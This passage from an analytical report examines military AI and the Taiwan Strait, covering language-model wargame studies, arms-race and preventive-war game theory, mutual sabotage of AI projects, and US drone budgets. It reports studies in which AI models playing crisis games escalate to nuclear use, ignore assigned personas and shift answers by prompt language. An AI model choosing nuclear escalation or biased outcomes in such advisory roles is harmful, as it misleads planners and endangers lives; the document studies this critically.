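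Payne's defenders could reply that the side willing to take bigger risks sometimes does better in real crises, and that a safe model should refuse to start a nuclear war even when the rules favour it. The second point is a good one, because the tournament shows that training did not give the models a firm rule against using nuclear weapons in a game. But that doesn't mean they would start a nuclear war if they were trying to keep a country safe.

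The results are also weak evidence about deterrence. Payne reports that opponents backed down after only 25 per cent of 268 nuclear-level moves, and concludes that nuclear threats rarely worked. But the effect of the threats is hard to judge without knowing how often the models would have backed down anyway. He also suggests that believable threats can speed up a conflict, because two copies of Claude, which found each other highly credible, reached nuclear use by turn 4. Two copies of GPT-5.2 found each other just as credible, but their game lasted all 40 turns without going beyond nuclear signalling, and one game of each kind is too few to settle whether he is right.

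For a similar experiment in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, League and Dawson (2026), analysts at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, had AI players run two nuclear-armed countries with an old border dispute. The players set their own goals and could make any move they described, rather than choosing from a list. They avoided war, and did so again when one side received new tactical nuclear weapons. When League and Dawson then told that side to resolve the dispute on its own terms, the players used nuclear weapons.

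League and Dawson ran each version only a few times, but that is enough to show that Payne's result doesn't carry over to every game. If models used nuclear weapons in 95 per cent of such crises, the chance of two games in a row without nuclear use would be one in 400. League and Dawson acknowledge that so few runs can't explain the difference. Their game differed from Payne's in both the goals and the freedom to invent moves, and they don't know which of the two mattered.

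Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, blame the models' training data for their tendency to escalate. The best-known books on nuclear strategy are about threats and resolve, and much less has been written about how to end a nuclear war or accept a defeat. Governments also exaggerate in public how willing they are to use nuclear weapons, because deterrence depends on it, and express their doubts in private. A model trained on published text would therefore learn the threats but not the doubts that governments express privately.

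That is plausible, but the training data can't be the whole explanation if a change of goal was enough to cause nuclear use in League and Dawson's game. The two explanations are compatible, since the goal could determine whether a model looks for ways to win, and the training data could determine which ways it finds. League and Dawson propose running a few hundred games with one model and one scenario, varying the goals and the choice of moves separately. The experiment would be inexpensive, and someone should run it before anyone cites these studies as proof that AI is inherently prone to escalation.

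Panda and Reddie object more broadly that games between models provide information about models, not about people. Payne agrees that nobody proposes to let language models make nuclear decisions. The tournament is therefore a reason to keep them away from such decisions and to check their advice carefully. It has little bearing on most of the drones that a faster build-up would add, since those wouldn't run a language model.

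### AI players in official wargames

The armed forces want to use AI to play wargames as well as to fight. *How AI Will Change the Way the Air Force Does Wargames* (Losey, 2026) reported on 30 November that the US Air Force plans to have AI play both the American side and the enemy. A year earlier, the Air Force had asked companies for systems in which AI agents represent "every entity" in a game and can play against each other, against people or alongside them. Eliahu Niewood, who directs the Air Force's studies and analysis, suggested building "personas" of commanders to reproduce the confusion of war.

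AI players are attractive because they could run thousands of games and change one assumption at a time, which human players rarely have time to do. The CSIS team managed only 24 runs of its invasion game with human players. Panda and Reddie prefer to keep people as the players and use AI to write scenarios, answer players' questions, suggest how an enemy might respond and analyse the notes afterwards. These uses are safer because a human designer can correct a bad suggestion before it affects the result.

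*Military service members to square off against AI in ‘Mindgame’ tournament* (Harper, 2026) reported that American service members and others would play against an AI opponent in a Marine Corps University tournament from 1 December 2026 to 1 April 2027. The games involve drone swarms and carrier groups. The company Strategy Robot built the opponent using game theory, so that it adapts its plans to what the human players do. Afterwards, players can discuss their mistakes with a language model.

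An AI opponent that is good at winning finds the moves that work best under the game's rules, which a real Chinese commander might not choose or be allowed to make. Playing against it could still be excellent practice. If the AI wins by exploiting an error in the rules, the win helps the game's designers but reveals little about China.

Personas are useful only if the model behaves like the person it is meant to represent. Lamparth and colleagues, using older models, found that even extreme descriptions of the players made no difference. Payne gave one leader a cautious character and the other an unpredictable one, and reported that each model kept its own style whichever leader it played. The result of an Air Force game with a simulated Chinese commander might therefore depend more on which company's model the Air Force had bought than on what is known about the PLA.

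Running more games would not correct a bias in the model. Suppose a real Chinese leadership would use nuclear weapons in 10 per cent of failed invasions, but the model playing it does so in 30 per cent. A thousand games would produce an estimate of about 30 per cent, with a margin of error of around three points. That would look much more precise than an estimate from 15 games with human players, but it would still be three times too high. League and Dawson compare repeating games with a biased model to weighing a steak a hundred times with the butcher's thumb on the scale.

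Such a bias could push the argument over military AI in either direction. If the AI playing the enemy attacked too readily, deterrence would seem weaker than it is, which would strengthen the case for a build-up. If it used nuclear weapons too readily when losing, a successful defence of Taiwan would seem too dangerous to attempt, which would support those who want the United States to stay out.

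Models may also repeat familiar stories. In League and Dawson's games about the Napoleonic Wars, France invaded Russia in 1812 every time, whatever had happened before. Published accounts of a war over Taiwan mostly follow a few patterns, such as a missile bombardment followed by a landing. A model trained on these accounts might launch that invasion even when a quarantine made more sense, and the result would look like independent support for the scenarios it had copied.

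The Air Force could check for this by giving the same crisis to several models and to human specialists on the PLA, and by changing details that ought to change the outcome. It should also try the prompts in Chinese. League and Dawson cite research showing that models give answers friendlier to a government that controls its country's press when prompted in that country's language, so language alone might change how the simulated Chinese commander behaves.

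## Models of arms races, deterrence and preventive war

Crisis games can't settle whether a military build-up prevents wars. Political scientists have studied that question since long before AI, often with simple models of two rival states. These models show which facts determine whether arming prevents a war or causes one, but they can't provide the odds of a war over Taiwan.

### Deterrence and the spiral

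In a 1976 book, the political scientist Robert Jervis described two ways in which states blunder into war. Course notes from MIT OpenCourseWare compare them. In both, a state expects its policy to make a rival give way, but the policy has the opposite effect. In the deterrence model, the state makes concessions to an aggressor, who concludes that the state is weak and attacks. In the spiral model, the state arms against a rival that is mainly afraid, and the rival arms in response.

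A different war illustrates each model. Before 1914, Europe's armies believed that whoever struck first would win, so each side's preparations alarmed the other. British leaders later concluded that conciliation could have prevented the First World War, and they treated Hitler as a man with limited grievances. Jervis (1978), in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, writes that their policy would have suited a Germany content with its borders, but that it "helped destroy Europe".

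The spiral arises from the security dilemma, which Jervis thinks is strongest when leaders don't see that their own defences alarm others. In 1949 Dean Acheson, the US secretary of state, agreed with a senator that only a country planning aggression had reason to fear the new NATO treaty. By that logic, a Soviet objection to the treaty was proof that the Soviet Union was planning aggression. An official who argued today that only an aggressor need fear a fleet of American drones would be reasoning the same way.

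The two models have opposite implications for Taiwan. A slow US military build-up makes an attack more likely if Xi Jinping is waiting for the United States to look weak, but a fast build-up might provoke an attack if he mostly fears losing the island for good.

### A game that turns on one number

Suppose two countries must each decide whether to build up military AI or hold back, without knowing what the other will do. The table shows what each outcome is worth to one country. The other country's payoffs are the same with the roles swapped.

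| | Rival holds back | Rival arms |
|---|---|---|
| **Country holds back** | 3 | 0 |
| **Country arms** | 4 or 2 | 1 |

If arming alone is worth 4, the game is a Prisoner's Dilemma. Each country does better by arming whatever its rival does, because it gets 4 instead of 3 if the rival doesn't arm and 1 instead of 0 if the rival does. Both therefore arm and get 1 each, although they would each get 3 if neither armed.

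If arming alone is worth only 2, the best response to restraint is restraint. Game theorists call this version the Stag Hunt, after Rousseau's story of hunters who can catch a stag together but may run after a rabbit if they doubt each other. If a country thinks its rival will hold back with probability p, restraint is worth 3p on average and arming is worth 2p + (1 − p). The two are equal when p is one half, so a country should hold back if it thinks its rival is more likely than not to do the same.

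Reassurance can end an arms race in the Stag Hunt, but not in a single round of the Prisoner's Dilemma, where a country gains by arming even if it fully trusts its rival.

Jervis thinks the fear of being exploited drives the dilemma more than anything else. In the Stag Hunt, if holding back against an armed rival were worth 0.5 instead of 0, a country would need only a one-in-three chance that its rival would hold back to justify doing the same. If it were worth −3, the country would need an 80 per cent chance. A state that can survive wrongly trusting its rival can wait and see. In the American debate over a crash programme to build the hydrogen bomb, opponents thought the United States was safe enough to survive a Soviet lead, while supporters thought that if the Soviets got the bomb first, "catastrophe becomes all but certain".

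### Which payoffs a Taiwan scenario supports

Wargames provide evidence about the right-hand column of the table. In the CSIS invasion game, China is always armed and always attacks, and the results indicate how much better the United States does with more missiles. This is decent evidence that the United States is better off arming if China arms (1 beats 0). But that is true in both versions of the game, so it doesn't help determine which version the two countries are playing. That depends on whether arming alone is better than mutual restraint, and a scenario that begins with a Chinese attack includes neither outcome.

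Jervis found the same gap in a 1903 British army memo about railways near the Persian-Afghan border. Its author compared what would happen if only Britain built railways there, if only Russia did, and if both did. He recommended building, but never mentioned the possibility that neither country would build, which Jervis says strongly biased the analysis.

The missing payoff, the value of being the only one to arm, may also differ between the two countries. It might be 4 for China, which wants to change Taiwan's status, but only 2 for the United States, which mostly wants to keep things as they are. China would then arm whatever the United States did, and the United States, knowing this, would arm too, so one dissatisfied country is enough to start the race. This is the best theoretical argument for a build-up, and it fits the evidence that China would probably keep building military AI if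 the United States stopped. However, Beijing may doubt that Washington is satisfied with the status quo, since a United States that could easily defeat a landing might stop discouraging Taiwan from declaring independence.

The table also equates restraint in military AI with military restraint in general. Even if neither side built AI weapons, China would still have its missiles and warships. If drones help defenders more than attackers, Taiwan is safer when both sides have them than under mutual restraint. Whether drones favour the defender depends on the type of drone.

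### Drones that only defend

Jervis identifies two conditions that weaken the security dilemma. One is that defence is cheaper than attack. If Taiwan can cancel out $100 million of new landing ships with $50 million of drones, China has to spend twice as much as Taiwan to keep its position, and might give up. If the drones cost $200 million, Taiwan will lose the race, because its economy is much smaller. Cheap drones and mines probably give Taiwan the advantage against ships. They are less likely to do so in the air, where China could use its own cheap drones to use up Taiwan's interceptors.

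The other condition is that a rival can tell defensive weapons from offensive ones. Jervis defines a purely defensive weapon as one that can keep an enemy out of a country's territory but can't enter the enemy's. Forts and naval forces with too little range to leave the coast come close. Many weapons are ambiguous. Anti-aircraft missiles look defensive, but Egypt could not have attacked Israel in 1973 without them.

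By this standard, much of the Hellscape plan is defensive. A mine off a Taiwanese beach, or a small drone that flies 5 km, doesn't threaten anyone on the mainland. The outer layer is less clearly defensive, because a drone that flies 300 km could cross the strait and hit a Chinese port or airfield, and the American LUCAS flies much further. A drone's owner could program it to attack only ships at sea, but Chinese planners couldn't confirm that by looking at the drone, and the owner could change the program overnight.

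Short-range drones on Taiwan mostly avoid the security dilemma because they don't make the mainland less safe. But they can't resolve the dispute over Taiwan. Beijing considers Taiwan part of China, so a force that makes the island impossible to capture denies Beijing something it wants, even if that force doesn't threaten the mainland.

Strong defences can also make a country bolder. Jervis cites a German foreign minister who predicted in 1936 that once Germany had fortified its western border, the countries of Central Europe would rethink their foreign policies, because France could no longer march into Germany. Beijing similarly fears that Taiwan will declare independence once drones protect it. Taipei and Washington could address this fear with political assurances while keeping the drones.

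### Why a declining state might attack

A build-up can also cause a war through its timing. In *Rationalist explanations for war*, the political scientist Fearon tries to explain why rational states keep fighting when war is so costly that they should nearly always prefer a deal. One of his explanations is that states hide how strong or determined they are. Another is that a state can't commit itself to honour a deal once it has become stronger, which can lead to preventive war, in which a rival fights now to avoid being in a weaker position later. Powell (2006) finds the same mechanism in pre-emptive attacks.

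Suppose two states dispute something worth 1 a year forever. One state is in decline, and its chance of winning a war will fall from 0.5 this year to 0.3 next year and stay there. A war would settle the dispute permanently and reduce each side's payoff by 0.1 a year. Both states value each year 0.9 times as much as the year before, so 1 a year forever is worth 10 today.

- War now: (0.5 − 0.1) × 10 = 4.0
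- The best peaceful deal: 1 today, plus 0.9 × (0.3 − 0.1) × 10 = 1.8 afterwards, or 2.8 in total

The rising state can offer everything it has this year, but from next year it will hand over only 0.2 a year, because that is all the declining state could then expect from fighting. The declining state therefore attacks. Both would do better if the rising state handed over 0.34 a year from next year, since the declining state would get about 4.1 and the rising state about 5.9, while each expects only 4.0 from war. But nobody could make the rising state keep a promise to do so.

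Small changes to the assumptions can prevent the war. If the declining state's chance of winning fell only to 0.45, peace would be worth 4.15 and the state would wait. It would also wait if war reduced its payoff by more than 0.4 a year, because fighting would then be worth less than the 1 it could have immediately. If it saw only a 30 per cent chance that the shift would happen, and could count on 0.4 a year otherwise, peace would be worth about 4.1 and it would again wait.

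Some historical cases fit these models. In *War and Misperception*, Jervis (1988) writes that Austria and Germany attacked in 1914 largely because they thought events were moving against them, and that Japan reasoned similarly in 1941. When Japan attacked Russia in 1904, its army put the odds of victory at fifty-fifty.

Other cases fit the theory less well. Monteiro and Debs (2018), in *An Economic Theory of War*, point out that in Fearon's and Powell's models a rising state should keep the peace and let its power grow, but they classify Germany and Japan in the Second World War as weak, rising states that fought. Jervis instead attributes Japan's actions to fear of decline. Because nearly every government has some trend to worry about, it is much easier to fit the theory to a war afterwards than to predict one with it.

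China has generally been the rising side in the dispute over Taiwan, so the theory implies that it has an incentive to wait. This is consistent with the American intelligence agencies' judgement that Beijing has no fixed timeline. A build-up could reverse that incentive. If Beijing believed that a drone fleet would cut its chance of taking the island from 0.5 to 0.3, it would have a reason to attack before the fleet was ready. The fleet could take years to build, since Taiwan's drone industry is still small and American deliveries are slow.

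Building fewer drones could avoid this danger, but so could building them quickly and with less publicity, which is an argument for speed that its advocates seldom make. Beijing may also be reluctant to start a preventive war. In the worked case, war is not worthwhile for Beijing if its costs exceed 40 per cent of the island's value to it, and a war with the United States could easily cost more than that. However, the peaceful deal in the model gives Beijing the whole of Taiwan for a year to buy time. Nobody can offer that, so a real deal would be less attractive to Beijing.

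### An AI lead as a reason for war

Most writing on AI and preventive war is about superintelligence, meaning AI that far surpasses people at almost everything. The first country to have it might be able to dominate all the others. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) argues that a rival could respond to an American superintelligence project with a limited attack on the infrastructure behind it. The rival might expect Washington to accept the loss of its lead rather than risk losing a city in a wider war. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, a post on the forum LessWrong, applies Fearon's theory and also finds a significant risk of war before any state develops superintelligence, mainly because of the commitment problem.

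*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues that policymakers, who have no experience of superintelligence, will probably dismiss it as science fiction rather than go to war over it. It also cites Fearon's own view that countermeasures could defeat even a superintelligent attacker. But a leader who wrongly feared a first strike might still be quick to attack in a crisis. Disbelief is also a fragile safeguard, because it will fade if AI keeps improving.

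*Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) examines how the United States could credibly promise not to "trample" its adversaries if it gained such an advantage. It concludes that this would be difficult if the adversaries were convinced that the United States would win the race and abuse its victory, but more promising if they were unsure. The worked case above is consistent with this, since the declining state attacks when it is certain of the shift and waits when it puts the chance at 30 per cent.

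Drones in the Taiwan Strait would shift the balance of power much less than decisive AI superiority would. They could change the result of one campaign, and China could respond with jammers, lasers and drones of its own. The arguments for drones and for AI superiority are often mixed together, which causes trouble for advocates of competition. If they promise that AI will give the United States decisive and lasting superiority, they describe the kind of shift that makes preventive war attractive. The more modest claim that drones make a landing harder is safer because it gives China less reason to attack first.

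### Taiwan's chip plants

Taiwan makes much of the world's supply of advanced chips, which the leading AI systems need. This gives China a possible second motive for attacking the island. If an American lead in AI depends on Taiwanese chips, an attack on Taiwan is also a preventive attack on that lead. China would struggle to capture the plants in working order, because they depend on foreign equipment, skilled engineers and a steady supply of electricity, but stopping production would be far easier.

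Others believe that the chips protect Taiwan, an idea known as the "silicon shield". They argue that China's industry also needs Taiwanese chips, that a halt in production would damage the whole world economy, and that the United States has more reason to defend an island it depends on. Trade has sometimes reassured nervous neighbours. In the 1970s, when Ethiopia wanted a guarantee that what is now Djibouti would not join a hostile alliance, a spokesman for the territory replied that the railway between them was the best possible guarantee.

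Jervis, who tells that story, nevertheless thinks that trade is rarely if ever enough to prevent a war between countries with large economies. The United States was Japan's most important trading partner before the Second World War, but this did not deter Japan from attacking. Dependence on foreign supplies also gave Japan a motive for conquest, and it expanded into China and Southeast Asia partly to secure them.

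American export controls probably weaken Taiwan's silicon shield by reducing what China would lose if chip production stopped. Suppose that a year of Taiwanese chips is worth 10 to the United States and 4 to China. If the controls reduced the value to China to 1, China would lose only 1 from a year's halt in production, while the United States would still lose 10. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said in November 2026 that Nvidia's second-tier H200 was the most advanced chip China could buy under licence. He also said that China was ordering few of them while it built up its own industry.

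The controls may be worth this downside if they slow the PLA's use of AI. New chip plants in the United States would reduce what China could gain by attacking Taiwan, but they would also give Americans less reason to fight for it.

### Deterrence by sabotage

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt and the technology executive Alexandr Wang, offers another way to prevent a decisive lead. It describes "mutual assured AI malfunction", or MAIM, modelled on Cold War mutual assured destruction. If any country came close to a dangerous advantage, its rivals would disable its AI project by covert sabotage, cyberattack or, at worst, bombing. Countries would expect this and so would not try to gain such an advantage. The three deny calling for attacks. They say they are describing a standoff that may soon exist anyway, and suggesting how to keep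 it stable.

Deterrence through the threat of sabotage is attractive because it would give a country that fears falling behind options short of war. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) agrees that mutual deterrence would slow both sides down, but argues that the standoff would become dangerously unstable if AI projects became very hard to hack or sabotage, because missile strikes would be the only threat left. Countries that expect sabotage have a strong reason to protect their projects against it.

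The comparison with nuclear deterrence is also imperfect. A country retaliates after a nuclear attack has clearly happened, but it would have to sabotage a rival's AI project before the project reached a threshold that nobody has defined, relying on intelligence about how close it was. A false alarm could start the conflict that the threat of sabotage was supposed to prevent. Taiwan's chip plants would be an obvious target, because stopping them would slow any project that used their chips.

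### Racing and agreed limits

The case for racing doesn't depend on war being likely. If China will arm in any case, the United States gets its worst payoff by holding back. A lead also strengthens the American negotiating position, since China has more reason to accept limits if it expects to lose a race. President Trump has said that "whoever wins AI wins." Bessent argues that American laboratories must stay ahead because that is the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks.

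If Trump is right, however, the country that expects to lose has a reason to fight before the race is over. The case for racing is more convincing for specific weapons, such as ship-seeking drones, where falling behind would be damaging but winning would not threaten China's survival.

Supporters of agreed limits don't have to assume China is friendly either. They can look for uses of AI where acting alone is worth 2 rather than 4, so that neither side wants to cheat. Letting a machine decide to launch nuclear weapons is a good candidate, because a leader who allowed it would gain a few minutes but lose control over the country's survival.

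Both sides also have reason to fear accidents. American and Chinese specialists quoted in AsiaOne's *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* (2026) say that if an AI system interfered with a nuclear command network, Washington or Beijing could have only minutes to work out whether the other had attacked. They want the two governments to prepare together for such an incident.

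Traditional arms control is in poor shape. New START, the treaty that limited American and Russian strategic nuclear forces, expired in February 2026 with nothing to replace it. Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026) describes AI in the nuclear field as one of the more promising areas for agreement. However, the easiest agreements on AI are easy because they forbid things that neither side much wants to do.

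### The talks in 2026

On 16 November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed the need to "maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". The statement has no means of enforcement and does not cover other weapons.

Trump and Xi went a little further at the White House in September 2026, setting up a regular dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) shows that the American text calls the subject "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI, while the Chinese text calls it AI. The two leaders also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. That may matter more for Taiwan than the AI channel, since a collision between warships is more likely to start a crisis than a rogue program is.

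Trump said at the time that he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted the United States to stay ahead. In November, Bessent said he expected the dialogue to cover how to test advanced models before release and keep "human judgment firmly in command", according to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen later that month. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions, but his descriptions of the agreement's scope ranged from "any military decisions" that AI makes to only "major military actions". Under the narrow version, a commander in the Taiwan Strait could launch a hundred drones and let each one choose its own ship, because a person had ordered the operation. The broad version might require a person to approve every target, which is impossible once China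 has jammed the radio links. Reuters' report relied on Bessent's account and quoted no Chinese official or agreed text.

Before the Shenzhen meeting, Lonergan (2026) wrote in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* that the dialogue and the incident channel should be judged as confidence-building measures, voluntary steps that help rivals avoid misunderstandings, and not as arms control. They don't restrain either country's work on AI or change the balance between them, and nobody can enforce or verify them. They are worthwhile as confidence-building measures, though a hotline is useful only if someone in Beijing answers it during a crisis.

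### Why software is harder to count than missiles

A limit on missiles is relatively easy to check because missiles are large, take years to build in quantity and usually need launchers that satellites can photograph. An engineer can copy software in seconds, store it anywhere and replace it after the inspectors leave, so a limit on it is harder to check. Two drones that look the same may differ only in whether they wait for a person's approval before attacking, and on some weapons the crew can change that setting.

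Suppose that 50 of a country's 1,000 drones carry forbidden software and inspectors examine 20 at random. If the software stays in place, the inspectors have a nearly two-in-three chance of finding at least one of them. If the country can remove the software before the visit and reinstall it afterwards, they will probably find nothing. Closer inspection might help, but a country that lets a rival study its targeting software also teaches the rival how to fool it.

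Governments could limit things that are easier to see, such as the range of drones, the number of launchers or the size of data centres. They could also agree on rules of behaviour, such as keeping automatic weapons switched off in peacetime when the other side's crewed ships are nearby. Neither side could check that the other's weapons were off, but a violation that killed someone would be hard to hide. Jervis recommends splitting a large bargain into small steps, so that each side can see whether the other has cooperated and loses little if it hasn't.

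The more a country gains by cheating, the faster inspectors would need to catch it. Suppose the two countries play the earlier Prisoner's Dilemma every year and value each year at 0.9 of the one before. Both hold back until one discovers that the other has been arming in secret, and then both arm for ever. If arming alone is worth 4 a year, cheating is worthwhile only if it stays hidden for more than ten years, so even slow inspections would be enough. If arming alone is worth 10 a year, cheating is worthwhile if it stays hidden for three. An agreement on short-range drones might therefore survive with mediocre inspections, whereas an agreement on superintelligence would need much better ones, and it would fail completely if a single year's lead were decisive.

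## How US strategies and budgets have used the Taiwan scenario

In the arms-race models, a country arms because of what it expects its rival to do. American officials have often given this reason for buying military AI, and since 2021 they have published enough strategies and budgets to test whether it explains the spending. Fear of the PLA explains the start of the drone build-up fairly well, but it explains much less of the 2027 request, which is far larger than any before it.

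### From "pacing challenge" to second place

Congress created the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, chaired by Eric Schmidt, in 2018. The commission published its final report on 1 March 2021, eight days before Admiral Davidson's testimony, so it could not have relied on his warning. The commissioners argued mainly from a broad technological rivalry with China. Taiwan mattered to them chiefly because it made nearly all the most advanced chips. They wanted the armed forces to be ready for AI by 2025 and the Pentagon to spend at least $8 billion a year on AI research.

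The Biden administration's 2022 National Defense Strategy called China the Pentagon's "pacing challenge", meaning the rival it should measure its forces against. It ranked deterring China ahead of deterring Russia and promised to support Taiwan's self-defence. The strategy didn't set a sum for AI, but it gave officials a standard way to justify any purchase, by arguing that it would help against the PLA.

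The Trump administration's strategy of January 2026 puts defending the American homeland first and deterring China second. It doesn't name Taiwan, but it calls for a "denial defense" along the First Island Chain, which runs from Japan through Taiwan to the Philippines. That would require much the same weapons as defending Taiwan, so the strategy may still be based partly on the Taiwan scenario.

### How Replicator began

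The fullest account of Replicator is *Move Fast and Scale*, by Kathleen Hicks, who launched the initiative, and Aaron Sherman, who wrote her speeches. The paper attributes the urgency behind Replicator to "the need to deter aggression in the face of rapid military advancement" by the PLA. It discusses "the PLA problem set" and what the American command in the Pacific had asked for, but never mentions Taiwan.

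Their story also shows that China wasn't the only reason. In June 2023 Joy Shanaberger, an adviser to Hicks, suggested picking one type of equipment and delivering it quickly, to prove that the Pentagon could change how it buys things. The team called the idea a "Trojan Horse" and later "The Thing", and looked for something to buy only after that.

Hicks thought of drones almost at once. The Pacific command wanted them, and she believed the armed services had resisted them for years. American manufacturers were also weak, because the Chinese company DJI dominated the commercial market for small drones. Replicator was therefore meant to counter the PLA, reform procurement and build up the American drone industry.

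The goal was "multiple thousands" of attritable autonomous systems in several domains, such as air and sea, within 18 to 24 months. Hicks's team chose that period because they thought some designs were nearly ready and because it fitted between budget cycles. They planned to spend about $1 billion over two years, mostly from money the Pentagon already had. Hicks and Sherman recall that Hicks publicly put the cost at about 0.5 per cent of the defence budget, but $500 million a year was closer to 0.06 per cent.

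To save time, the Replicator team ran approvals in parallel. Normally one office confirms that the armed forces need a weapon, then sends a memo to the next office, which checks again. For Replicator, officials from each office joined a secure call and decided together. Hicks approved the first group of systems in December 2023, less than four months after the announcement, in a process that can take one to two years. Deliveries began in May 2024.

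She approved a second group that summer, with more emphasis on software that would let different kinds of drones work together. By November 2024 more than 30 companies had won contracts, and three-quarters of them were not traditional defence contractors. The Pentagon had become faster at choosing weapons and suppliers, though this did not guarantee that the drones would work.

### What Replicator delivered

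Hicks and Sherman write that Replicator was on track when they left office in January 2025. A former military official who left the programme's coordinating office that June said "hundreds" of systems had been delivered by then and thousands more were on contract. The programme's deadline was the end of August.

If "hundreds" meant as many as 999, the average since May 2024 was about 77 a month. Reaching even 2,000 by the deadline would have taken roughly 400 a month, about five times that rate. Such an increase is possible once factories are running, but nobody has published evidence that it happened. Hicks and Sherman say they don't know whether the programme met its goal on time or, if it didn't, why.

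The technology also had problems. Reuters reported in August 2025 that a drone boat had stalled during a navy test off California and another had run into it. In an earlier test, a drone boat under tow suddenly accelerated and capsized the boat towing it. The Wall Street Journal reported the next month that some Replicator systems were unreliable and others were too expensive or too slow to make in quantity. The Pentagon had also struggled to find software that could coordinate large numbers of drones from different companies.

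The last problem, coordination software, matters most to the argument about AI. Expanding production can fix high prices and slow output, but thousands of separate drones would need coordination software to act as one force. The Hellscape plan for Taiwan needs less of this software because each outer-layer drone attacks the first ship it finds.

### The founders and their critics

Critics complained about Replicator almost from the start. Hicks announced it before choosing any systems and without naming a budget, and one defence executive dismissed it as "baseless PR spin". In December 2023, Politico quoted executives who had just met Hicks and found the plans confusing. Senators who control defence spending had already warned the Pentagon against starting new projects outside the normal budget process. In the House, Mike Gallagher worried that the money would be taken from long-range missiles,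 but Hicks promised it would not.

Hicks and Sherman reply that they kept the details secret because China would try to steal them. They announced the goal early so that Pentagon officials could not weaken it. They also blame Congress, which passed the 2024 defence budget six months late and then no regular budget for 2025. They concede that naming a total cost sooner might have prevented some of the criticism.

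The complaint about Congress is fair, because a programme that relies on shifting money between accounts suffers when nobody knows how much money they hold. The defence of secrecy is weaker, because secrecy may have protected the designs but also prevents outsiders from checking the founders' claim of success.

Hicks and Sherman also argue that announcing the goal had deterrent value. They have good evidence that Beijing noticed. Within days of the launch, Chinese state television showed a hologram of Hicks beside a newsreader, and a year later it broadcast a half-hour special about the programme. But they also quote Chinese commentators who called Replicator "a fantasy". If the commentators meant it, the announcement attracted attention without convincing China that an attack would fail.

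The best evidence Replicator's founders have for the programme is that their successors kept the idea. Admiral Paparo, the Pacific commander, said in December 2025 that Replicator was "very much alive". Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, who rejected much else from the Biden years, praised it to Congress. These endorsements show that the programme won political support, but they give little indication of how its drones would perform against a Chinese fleet.

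### From $225.9 million to $54.6 billion

When the two years ended, the work passed to the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group (DAWG), under Special Operations Command. DAWG received $225.9 million for 2026. In April 2026 the Pentagon asked for $54.6 billion for 2027, about 242 times as much, according to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon officials broadly detail $55 billion drone plan under DAWG*.

Some documents give $53.6 billion because they leave out $1 billion in the regular budget. The Pentagon put the other $53.6 billion in a proposed reconciliation bill, a special kind of budget law that the Senate can pass with a simple majority. The Department of War's *Fiscal Year 2027 Mandatory Budget Overview* (2026) divides that part as follows:

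| Purpose | Amount | What it would pay for |
|---|---|---|
| Buying drones | $16.9 billion | Uncrewed systems for air, land, sea surface and underwater |
| Defence against drones | $14.4 billion | Interceptors and other protection, including at more than 250 sites |
| Supply | $13.5 billion | Leased sites, container platforms and commercial transport |
| Collaborative autonomy | $4.5 billion | Software and controls that let systems work together |
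| People and training | $4.3 billion | Operators, planners, exercises and maintenance |

Less than a third of the money would go to drones, but that would still be enough to buy about 300,000 LUCAS drones at $55,000 each.

The rise of 24,070 per cent is misleading. The Pentagon describes the $53.6 billion as a "multi-year investment", while the $225.9 million was for a single year. The lower figure also leaves out money from the reconciliation law that Congress passed in July 2025. Hicks and Sherman estimate that $4 billion to $8 billion of that money went to expanding the kinds of systems Replicator had bought.

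Across the whole department, the Pentagon's request for autonomous systems and counter-drone weapons grew more than fourfold in a year, from $16.5 billion for 2026 to more than $70 billion for 2027, according to DefenseScoop's *DOD moves to make its largest-ever investment in drones and anti-drone weapons*. That growth is still remarkable, and it is a fairer comparison than the 242-fold increase.

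### What the request has to do with Taiwan

The eight sections of the Pentagon's overview don't mention Taiwan or China. In them, the Pentagon justifies the drone funding by citing "lessons learned from recent conflicts". Lieutenant General Steven Whitney, who helped present the budget, gave Ukraine as his example and said American forces needed to learn from its use of drones against other drones. Some of the plans are classified and may well discuss Taiwan.

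Some of the budget's contents suit a war over Taiwan better than others. A supply network that works under attack would be especially useful in the Pacific, where American forces would fight far from home, and so would drones that travel on or under the sea. But the overview gives particular attention to "small aerial drones", many of which could not cross the Taiwan Strait, and the money to protect more than 250 sites would be useful against almost any opponent with drones.

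The largest AI item has even less to do with the strait. The Pentagon wants $46 billion for computing centres and related infrastructure, about ten times what it wants for collaborative autonomy. It argues that its separate chip clusters are inefficient and that it should own more of its computing. The centres could help analysts find targets, but a drone searching for a ship can't use them when its communications are jammed.

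In dollar terms, the Pentagon's request for DAWG is about 31 times as large as its request for LRASMs, the anti-ship missiles that the CSIS team made its top priority for purchase after its invasion game. According to the Congressional Research Service's *FY2027 Defense Budget* (2026), the Pentagon asked for $1.75 billion for 2027 to buy 333 LRASMs. That number is far higher than the 88 in its plan for 2023, and nearly three-quarters of the number that American forces fired in a week of the game.

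The Pentagon's priorities may still be right. Its missile order is close to the most it can buy in a year under current arrangements, so more money might not produce more missiles soon. But if the Pentagon had based its budget on the Taiwan games, it would probably have done more to remove that limit before spending tens of billions of dollars on systems the games never tested.

Hegseth has since proposed a separate military command for drones. When he announced it on 30 September 2026, he compared cheap drones to the English longbows that defeated a larger French army at Agincourt in 1415. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, reports that the command is due to start work by October 2027. The mission statement she quotes is about building drones quickly and cheaply and "winning the cost exchange", and doesn't name an opponent.

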